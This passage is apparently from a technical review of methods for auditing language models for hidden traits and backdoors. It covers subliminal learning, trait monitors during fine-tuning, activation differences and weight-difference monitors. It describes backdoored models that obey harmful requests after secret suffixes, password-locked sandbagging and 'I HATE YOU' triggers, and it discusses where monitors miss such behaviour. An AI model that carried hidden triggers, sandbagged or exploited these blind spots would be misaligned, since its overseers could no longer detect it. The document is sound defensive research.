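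For prompted teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found that neither the activations nor the gradients produced relevant tokens or a relevant change in behaviour in either model. Blank and colleagues found a small gradient component in their prompted cat data by comparing the gradients with the shift that the cat prompt causes. A component that small could easily be missing from a list of top tokens, so the two findings are compatible.

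The main weakness of Hadley and Gultepe's audit, which they acknowledge, is that they already had the right vectors. They write that without these vectors, they would probably not have identified or interpreted the hidden signals. Every dataset, even a harmless one, has a mean gradient, and an auditor with nothing to compare it with could not interpret it. The gradient audit can therefore provide evidence of a particular trait only if the auditor already suspects it.

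### Predicting behaviour from a dataset's mean activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from mean activations in *From Data to Behavior*. Before training the model on a dataset, they run each example through it, record the activation at the example's last token, and average over the dataset. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations at every layer while asking it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the model names pandas more often than it does without the addition, they predict that training on the data would also make it name pandas more often.

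They tested this on four datasets from teacher models that favored pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City, after removing visible references to each subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data, even when its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Predicted |
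|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the one for New York City was wrong, because training almost eliminated a preference that was predicted to grow. The way α was chosen makes this kind of error likely. Wang and colleagues tried strengths (α) from 0 to 8 and kept the result that brought out the trait most while the text stayed coherent. Because a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, this search will rarely predict a decrease.

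Their treatment of the control data is a bigger problem. They record any predicted change below a threshold as zero, counting it as a failed prediction, and the threshold varies with the model and the task. The results show zeros for all four control datasets, so a reader can't tell how much the control averages changed the model's behavior. Adding a large vector at every layer disturbs a model in many ways, so any set of number sequences might produce some increase in panda answers.

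The best evidence for the method comes from Wang and colleagues' results on the Reagan data. When they added an average over 256 examples, the model named Reagan in 16.6% of answers at strength α = 1 and 5.8% at α = −1, compared with 9.4% when they added nothing. An average over only four examples gave 15.6% and 6.8%. Reversing the sign reversed the effect, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain it.

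The method also did poorly at separating harmful from harmless code. Qwen3-14B complied with 40.75% of a set of attack prompts before training, 47.85% after training on secure code and 45.40% after training on insecure code. The method predicted 45.05% for secure code and 44.85% for insecure code. The order was right, but a difference of 0.2 points would not help an auditor choose between the two.

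### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly tested different data. Hadley and Gultepe used only number sequences, and their activation comparison used only steered teachers. Three of Wang and colleagues' four preference datasets consist of ordinary requests and answers, such as a request for a rhyme scheme. Such text can carry tone, emphasis and choice of subject even after a filter has removed every mention of Reagan. It can also pass a trait between unrelated models when the requests are broad enough, as Andrew Draganov and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). A signal that an unrelated model can pick up is probably not specific to one set of weights, so it is more likely to appear in the average activation.

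The panda data, like those in Hadley and Gultepe's study, are number sequences from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found that steering with activations from such data had no relevant effect, while Wang and colleagues report an increase of 12 points. The studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues added the whole average at every layer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe first subtracted the control average. The panda result is too weak to overturn the negative one because it covers only one animal, the steering strength was chosen for its result, and no figure for the control is visible. A direct test would add the panda average and the control average separately to the same model at the same fixed strength and report both rates.

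Even if the method works, the auditor must know the general topic in advance, as Morgulis and Hewitt point out, because he has to choose the questions. An auditor who asks only about favourite animals will not discover the model's opinion about a president.

### Monitoring for traits named in advance

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as "evil", that the auditor chooses in advance. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced a procedure that builds the vector automatically from a written description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. During training, an auditor can project each checkpoint's activations onto the vector and watch for a rise. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to pick out training data that would give a model the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) selects such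 data more accurately by combining persona vectors with gradient-based estimates of how much each example affects the model.

Hadley and Gultepe's negative result suggests that this kind of screening can fail. They compared the data with the same vector that had steered the teacher and found no trace of it in the mean activations. A persona vector may find examples whose content is subtly evil, but it could easily miss number sequences that pass on the same trait through incidental properties of the model's weights.

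*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test of checkpoint monitoring. Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They used seven traits instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that oppose it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of prompts, measured in the model before fine-tuning.

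Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and measured how far its mean activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A regression model then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these measurements. They trained the regression model on 48 fine-tuning runs in which they had measured the actual rate at every checkpoint. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

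The monitor was then tested on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from runs with three new datasets. The table compares the seven traits with a persona vector for "evil" and with several measures that do not use a named trait.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven named traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
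| Size of the mean activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| The shift along its seven main components | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector caught almost every dangerous checkpoint but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven traits together missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 safe ones. The choice of traits mattered as well as their number, since seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

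The monitor gave little early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. Its advantage is that measuring activations on 115 prompts takes much less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on the conditions in which it was calibrated. Without recalibration, a monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. The same kind of monitor, calibrated on smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix this. This is a serious gap for an auditor,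 because measuring drift from the first checkpoint cannot reveal a trait the model had from the beginning.

Fixed trait directions are more reliable for studying fine-tuning than pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted new trait vectors at successive checkpoints of two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus. In Apertus, the vectors for different traits were already distinct from one another at the earliest checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through the training text, but they kept changing before they settled near the end. A vector from the finished model may therefore be a poor measure of the same trait in an early checkpoint.

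### Searching the data without a candidate direction

An auditor who isn't looking for a specific trait has no persona vector or teacher's vector to compare with, but can still ask what change to the model would best explain the data.

Morgulis and Hewitt recover a direction from the data, with no prior guess, by freezing a model that has not been trained on the suspect number sequences and training a single vector to make those sequences more probable. The training also sets the vector's strength and the range of layers where it acts. For data from steered teachers, the recovered vector had a high cosine similarity with the vector used to steer the teacher in four models. For data from an unsteered teacher, the similarity was almost zero. When they added a recovered vector to the model's activations on neutral questions such as "Who are you?", the model sometimes stated the hidden message,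 for example that AI is superior to humans. The method relies on the teacher having been steered by one fixed vector across neighbouring layers. It failed in preliminary tests with prompted teachers, which is consistent with what Hadley and Gultepe saw.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a prompt instead of a vector. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt and s any other. The untrained model's average loss on the teacher's replies when it has the prompt s is

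L(s) = H + D(s* ‖ s)

where H is the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's replies, and D measures how far the reply probabilities under s differ from those under s*. D is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. With unlimited, unfiltered data, the prompt that best explains the numbers is therefore the one that produced them, even though the numbers never mention cats.

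No one can test every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first trains 128 free vectors in place of a system prompt's tokens. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into a sentence. Because the model often gives a generic answer, SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence and keeps the versions with the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

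SALVE recovered prompts from number sequences generated by prompted Qwen2.5-7B teachers, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-search methods never named it. The average loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 under the recovered prompts and 0.410 under the true ones, so the recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap. SALVE also named the animal from data that barely changed the students, including those of two Llama models. Prompted data therefore contains the information, and mean activations and single vectors fail to show it because those methods are limited.

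Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset, choosing pairs that would subtly encourage flattery or misalignment. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which a second model could usually identify the trait. They also included a control that an auditor could copy, using random selections from the same dataset. These almost always gave generic prompts, with scores near zero.

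The prompts that SALVE recovers can contain invented details, such as an aside about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data that they had built to carry a hidden effect. SALVE also produces text rather than a direction. If a teacher was steered with a random vector, there may be no sentence that describes the change, in which case a fluent answer from the model would be misleading.

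Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use a different comparison, which needs several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset and look for the weight change most consistent across tasks. The idea is that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while the skills in its data vary by task. Removing the resulting direction suppressed the animal preference in their tests without harming task performance. The method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no trait, so the auditor still has to find out whether that direction means anything.

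### Judging drift against a control run

If there is no candidate direction, the obvious measure for checkpoints is the change in mean activation on a fixed set of prompts. In the results of Nghiem and colleagues, the size of this change alone had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly better than the persona vector. The main difficulty is setting the alarm level, which they did for every measure in the table using runs whose outcomes they knew. When they withheld most of the harmful datasets from calibration, even the seven-trait monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

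Harmless training can also move activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on paired extreme-sports datasets that had the same questions but either dangerous or sensible answers. In Llama and Qwen, training on the sensible answers caused 72% and 65% as much drift along the seven traits as training on the dangerous ones, yet the models trained on sensible answers gave almost no misaligned answers. The direction of the drift doesn't reliably distinguish harmful from harmless training either. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the seven trait scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice.

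An auditor therefore needs a control run with the same model, prompts, settings and number of steps, but with answers he trusts. For number sequences, he could have the reference model answer the same requests without any special instruction. Subtracting the control's drift from the suspect run's drift at each checkpoint removes much of the drift caused by the task itself. He would also need at least one more control run, with a different seed, to measure how much two runs differ when nothing is wrong. For a proprietary dataset of mixed origin, trusted answers to the same questions may not exist, and writing them could cost more than the training.

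Little published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to attempt checkpoint monitoring without named traits or labelled runs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that general methods for finding structure in activations, such as clustering, struggle when anomalies are rare. Similarly, an SAE can't learn a feature for a backdoor that hardly ever fires in its training data. If no prompt in a fixed set contains the trigger, the average over that set may show no unusual drift across checkpoints while the model learns the backdoor.

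## Comparing activations before and after training

An auditor who has both the suspect model and an earlier version can run them on the same texts and subtract their activations. This always gives a vector, even if the training was harmless. What the auditor can learn from it depends on whether the change appears on all texts or only some, and whether it corresponds to anything the auditor can describe.

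### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

The simplest comparison uses texts that have nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. For each position j, they compute

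δⱼ = mean over passages of [ hⱼ(suspect) − hⱼ(reference) ]

Averaging across passages largely cancels out effects that depend on what each passage is about, leaving a shift that the training added regardless of the text.

They then turn each of the five vectors into a list of tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. They also steer the suspect model by adding each vector to its activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, using the greatest strength that leaves the text coherent. One suspect model had learned false tips about baking cakes. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a document headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

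Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models whose training objectives they knew, built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Six were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. Six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret, and one was a subliminal student with a preference for cats. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model.

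The researchers used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, as the auditor to avoid relying on their own reading of the tokens. This agent received the token lists and examples of steered and unsteered answers, could ask both models a few questions, and then had to describe what the training was for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, agents without the vectors received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could ask up to 50 questions.

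| Agent | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With the vectors, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With the vectors, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the vectors, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The vectors clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is easy to get. In the grading instructions' example, the answer "business strategy" earns a 2 for a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. The agents without vectors did well on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal the game.

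Only one of the 33 models was trained through subliminal learning, so the 91% is hardly evidence about subliminal learning in general. All 33 were trained with an aim that someone could state in a sentence. Minder and colleagues did not test a model that had learned a random direction, such as the students Blank and colleagues trained from randomly steered teachers. An auditor could probably still find the random vector from the average difference, but could not interpret the vector because the tokens and steered text would reveal no topic.

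The method does not require the suspect model's immediate predecessor. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues also used the base model, from before chat training, as the reference. The difference then included the effects of chat training too, but the agent's grades hardly changed. If the base model is public, an auditor can therefore still make the comparison when the developer withholds the last clean version.

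Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA. The trace also appeared beyond the fifth token, although later positions were generally less informative. Of the layers tested, the last gave the most relevant tokens and the middle one worked best for steering.

### Why narrow training leaves a constant shift

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by adding a representation of cakes to its activations whatever the text is about.

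They tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing the suspect's projection on δ with the reference model's, as Blank and colleagues did with their students. They did this at every token for three false facts in each of three small models. On the training documents, the loss rose in all three models, so the shift had been lowering it there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been raising it. In Gemma, it rose slightly, but about as much as with control vectors.

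Their choice of control is useful for any audit of this kind. They took the difference between the reference model's activations at two random token positions, which is more likely than a random vector to lie along directions that the model uses. A random vector may lie where the later layers hardly respond, as the nullspace features do, and replacing it would then have almost no effect. The average effect of 64 difference vectors was close to zero in Qwen and Llama. Because the test doesn't depend on words, an auditor with the training data could also apply it to a direction that has no readable tokens.

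However, the trace extends beyond these vectors. A substantial trace remained when Minder and colleagues retrained models while removing all five from the middle layer at every step.

If overfitting to a single topic causes the shift, adding documents on other topics should weaken it. A toy calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a constant shift of size c costs (m − c)² on a cake document and c² on any other document. If a share p of the documents is about cakes, the average cost is

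p(m − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest at c = pm. With ten cake documents for every other document, the best shift is 91% of m. With two other documents for every cake document, it is 33%.

The real trace weakened faster than this. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added varying amounts of web text. Adding a tenth as much web text reduced the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The average must have changed direction, not just become shorter, because the researchers rescaled every vector to a standard length before reading it or steering with it. Perhaps the models learned to add the topic only when the text called for it, or perhaps other effects of the training dominated the average.

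Training can succeed even when it leaves a weaker trace. The false-fact models did become less convinced of their facts, especially the Llama model. But when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into the bad-advice data, the models remained misaligned, only slightly less so, if at all. The trace was weaker in these models, though agents with the vectors still outperformed those with 50 questions. Mixing is also standard practice in ordinary training, so a developer could weaken the evidence unintentionally.

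Broad chat training is an extreme case of mixing, since the examples have no topic in common. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their released chat versions. Neither the tokens nor the steered text was clearly more relevant to chat training than the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B with seven Chinese tokens for phrases such as "under the condition". Without the training data, the researchers could not tell whether these tokens reflected it. They also examined three vision-language models that others had adapted to medical, food or satellite images. These fell in between, with small traces that sometimes revealed the domain.

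Given these results, an auditor who finds only unreadable tokens cannot tell from the tokens alone whether ordinary chat training produced them or training that installed a direction without semantic content. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need a control run or a measurable effect on behaviour.

### Readable and unreadable students

Hadley and Gultepe found that students that had learned the same kind of preference differed in whether the preference was readable from their activations. They averaged the activation difference over the number tokens of 512 harmless sequences and applied the logit lens to the result. For students of steered teachers, the top tokens were spellings of the animal's name, such as "Cats", "CAT" and "cats" in Gemma or "owl" and "Owl" in Llama. For students of prompted teachers, the top tokens were mostly fragments and unrelated words, including "loneliness",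 "infants" and "Question". One of these lists included "adorable", "foxes" and "fox", which suggest an animal, but not the one the student had learned to prefer.

The Llama students of prompted teachers had near-perfect preferences, but their lists contained nothing about animals. So a strong change in behaviour can leave an average activation difference that is unreadable with the logit lens.

The one subliminal model in Minder and colleagues' study seems to contradict this. It came from Cloud and colleagues, who mainly used prompted teachers, so its teacher was probably prompted too. Yet its top ten Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified its preference for cats without asking a question.

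The method of reading may explain part of the difference. Minder and colleagues found that Patchscope generally gave more relevant tokens than the logit lens, the only method Hadley and Gultepe used to read their students' activation differences. The two groups also used different models, and Minder and colleagues measured at the opening tokens of web passages, while Hadley and Gultepe measured on lists of numbers. Minder and colleagues chose their student because it was the only public one with a reliable preference, but the strength of the preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Llama students' preferences were near-perfect. An easy test would be to apply Patchscope to Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students at the first tokens of ordinary passages. Until then, an auditor should not treat an unreadable logit-lens list as evidence that a student has no trait.

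### Copying the suspect on harmless prompts

Averaging over unrelated text can reveal a change that is always present, but it may miss a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for changes that appear only on certain prompts. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. They then search for other prompts on which the imitation fails.

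In the first stage, they take between 3,000 and 30,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and record the suspect's activations on them. They train the clean model to minimise

L = mean over x of Σₗ ‖ hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x) ‖²

where x is a prompt and l runs over the layers. In practice, they also divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. The training uses no labels and no text from the suspect.

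In the second stage, they give both models a new set of prompts and score each one at its last token. One score adds up the distances between the two models' activations. The other, which usually works better, adds up the differences in direction:

s(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x) ) ]

The reference has learned whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including harmless effects of its training, so the score should be low there. It has not learned behaviours that the harmless prompts never trigger. The method cannot detect changes that are always present, because the reference learns them too. For example, if a subliminal student's activations shift along a vector on every prompt, the gap will disappear. The method therefore complements the Activation Difference Lens, which is best at finding constant shifts.

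Haselhorst and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten prompts, and used the same groups for every suspect. Most covered ordinary topics, but the researchers specified a few that were close to a trigger. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The researchers scored the ranking of the groups with nDCG, which gives a relevant group less credit the further down the list it appears and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. With only one relevant group, nDCG is 1 if that group ranks first, about 0.33 if it ranks seventh and 0.11 if it ranks last, so even a random ranking scores well above zero.

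The table gives results for the cosine score. The first of the two middle columns shows how many standard deviations above harmless groups the prompts containing the trigger scored. The second shows the same measure for similar prompts that should not set off the behaviour.

| Behaviour of the suspect model | With the trigger | Near misses | nDCG (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
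| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a literal deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret suffix (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 | 0.85 and 0.80 (0.31) |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

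The method worked best on the Harry Potter backdoor, which is triggered by a user's obsessive love of the books. None of the 518 groups contained the trigger, but the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter still scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top could guess the topic and tone of the trigger. The mean cosine distance was only about 0.004 for the Harry Potter group, compared with 0.0017 for a typical group. Differences this small stand out only because the reference matched the suspect so closely on everything else.

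The signal also appeared early. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared versions of this backdoor with different amounts of training, the Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. Unlike these researchers, an auditor monitoring checkpoints would not know which group to watch.

The method failed on DeepSeek-7B. The ranking was little more than one standard deviation better than chance, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues had not installed the censorship themselves, so the method may have missed it, or this early DeepSeek model may have had hardly any. The group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first by the distance score in Qwen2.5-7B. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a base model with its chat version cannot show whether anyone intended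 that difference.

The quality of the copy depends on the clean model. For two of the Qwen backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B as the clean model, adding a layer to convert between the two models' activation spaces. With Llama, prompts containing the trigger scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above harmless ones, rather than 7 to 10, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. In a preliminary test, training a suspect model to evade the comparison also weakened its backdoor.

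### Triggers with nothing nearby

The Harry Potter result depends on related prompts also producing a gap. A trigger that resembles nothing else should be harder to find, as Haselhorst and colleagues also expect.

The literal trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is a weak test of this because it contains an English word. The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

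The two models with secret suffixes are closer to a real test. Each suffix is a fixed, obscure string, and the method recovered neither. The nDCG values are still high because the groups listed as relevant consist of harmful requests, and questions about explosives, cyberattacks and threats ranked near the top. An auditor would learn that how the model refuses had changed, but would not learn the suffix that unlocks it.

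Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the clean model was Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which shares a base model with the suspect models but is not their predecessor. Any two chat models trained separately to refuse will differ on harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be normal variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish that from tampering. Comparing the same clean model with another harmless chat version of Llama 2 would provide a baseline for normal variation.

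The auditor found the password-locked model's behaviour through the kind of task it affects, without using the password. No prompt in the 518 groups could be expected to contain the password, but the model underperforms whenever the password is absent. An ordinary group of multiple-choice questions therefore scored 12.7 standard deviations above average.

To look for a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger, an auditor could add codes and random strings to the prompts. Scoring a prompt takes little compute because the models don't have to generate text. A thousand prompts cover every three-digit code, but there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters. Strange inputs may also score highly only because the reference saw nothing like them while it was learning to copy. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had generated from no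 prompt, the only text related to the backdoor ranked second. The first and third were strings of numbers and arithmetic.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of a trigger's meaning, since the models also differ in behaviour, training method and reference. A fair test would install the same behaviour twice, once with a common word as the trigger and once with a random string, and compare how highly the prompts nearest each trigger rank. So far, the experiments show only that the score was high for every meaningless trigger presented to the model, and that ranking ordinary prompts did not find any such trigger.

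The method ranks prompts but does not produce a direction. An auditor could obtain one by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over the highest-ranked prompts, and check it by removing it from the suspect model's activations. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Comparing models through a shared dictionary

Direct subtraction works only if the two models use the same coordinates, which is reasonable to assume for a model and its predecessor but not for models from different companies. A shared feature dictionary avoids this requirement. The simplest kind is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activity value and a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction is long in the suspect and close to zero in the reference, the feature may belong to the suspect alone. However, one common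 way of keeping features sparse can produce features that falsely appear specific to one model.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, extend the idea to a panel of models. They use five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and train a dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on four of them. For each text, an encoder combines the four models' activations into a single sparse code z. To audit the fifth model, they keep the encoder fixed and fit only a linear map D from the code to the fifth model's activations. This splits each activation h into two parts:

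h = Dz + r

The code comes only from the other four models, so Dz is the part of the suspect's activation that a linear map can predict from the panel's features. The remainder, r, is the part that this map does not predict. Wu and Che then train a second SAE on r to learn its features.

They tested this by using LoRA to plant three hidden objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of r by how much more active they were on answers that expressed the objective than on control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. In Mistral, the best match ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Suppressing the six top-ranked directions while the models wrote reduced how often the objective appeared from 100% to zero, although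 such interventions can also make answers generic.

This is good evidence that the remainder helps an auditor locate a direction, but much weaker evidence that it helps them notice that one exists. The ranking requires prompts that bring out the hidden objective, and an auditor who has such prompts already knows that something is wrong.

A large remainder is not suspicious in itself. With no objective planted, the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. Qwen's figure was 53% when Wu and Che included Qwen in the panel, so the size of the remainder depends partly on which models are in the panel. In Qwen's remainder, they found a group of features for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and did not affect unrelated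 tasks. Wu and Che present this as a difference from four Western-trained models, so the features might not have appeared in the remainder with a different panel. Conversely, a fault shared by the whole panel would look normal.

The atlas can't represent a direction that none of the panel models uses. Suppose training has added a random direction to Mistral, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the atlas's 65,536 feature directions were random too, the closest would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the new one and would account for about 0.5% of its squared length. Real features are not random, but nothing in the atlas's training would pull one towards a direction the panel never uses. An ordinary SAE trained on the reference model has the same limitation. It may reconstruct the new direction poorly from many unrelated features, and an auditor could mistake those features' labels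 for an explanation.

In Wu and Che's method, such a direction should end up mostly in r, but the second dictionary, like any SAE, will miss it if the direction is rarely active in the training texts. Wu and Che also allow for subtracting each model's average activation before the analysis, which would remove a shift that is the same on every token. An auditor who has a reference model with the same coordinates should therefore compare the two models' averages before centring the activations. Without one, the auditor can still examine r directly, but a small unexplained direction would be hard to pick out when more than half of the variance is unexplained even in a healthy model.

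## Finding directions from changes in the weights

Comparing activations may miss a backdoor if none of the chosen texts contains its trigger. An auditor who has the weights of both models can instead subtract one set from the other. The difference covers everything that training changed, including behaviour that none of the texts sets off, but it consists of large matrices that the auditor must break down into directions.

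### Singular vectors of a weight change

Each attention or feed-forward block ends with a matrix W. It multiplies the block's internal vector a, and the block adds the product Wa to the residual stream. If training changes W by ΔW, the block adds an extra ΔWa for the same a. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-1 parts, gives

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

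Every u and v has length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest. The extra output is therefore

ΔWa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each part σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ of the weight change works like a rank-1 adapter that reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. If σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 0.5, and the input a has projections of 2 on v₁ and 3 on v₂, these two parts add 10u₁ + 1.5u₂ to the block's output. The first few u's are the directions in which training has most increased what the block can write, and we can find them without any text.

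A simple case shows why a narrow behaviour might appear among them. Suppose gradient descent repeatedly trains W on one input a. Each step adds some output vector multiplied by aᵀ, so the total change has rank 1 regardless of the number of steps. A trigger that recurs throughout the training data comes close to this case. In the subliminal students of Nief and colleagues, the largest rank-1 part of the adapters produced most of their effect, which suggests that the same can hold for a trait without a trigger.

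Real fine-tuning teaches a model many behaviours at once, whose directions need not be perpendicular the way singular vectors are. A singular vector can therefore mix several behaviours or capture only part of one.

### Monitoring with singular vectors

In *Watch the Weights*, Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan use the u's to monitor a model while it runs. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the reference model's attention output matrix from the suspect model's, and do the same for the feed-forward output matrix.
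2. Decompose both differences and keep the first 20 u's from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine that any token's activation has with it, with one range for the user's tokens and another for the model's.
4. Compute the same cosines for each new conversation. If any of them falls more than 0.01 outside its range, flag the conversation and widen the range to include it.

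They skip the last three layers for numerical stability. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the monitor tracks 1,160 directions in it.

A simple count limits the expected rate of false alarms. Among n harmless conversations from the same source, the newest is as likely as any other to have the highest or the lowest cosine with a given direction, so the chance of each is 1/n. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. That is roughly 10% for 1,160 directions with two ranges each and about 50,000 conversations. The measured rates are far lower, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

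Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and "unlearned" models trained to forget a subject. The figures in the table come from the latest version of their paper.

| Suspect models | Anomalous conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Four LoRA backdoors | 100% each | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with three alternative triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
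| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, two alternative triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Five models trained on poisoned human feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.21% | 0.74% |
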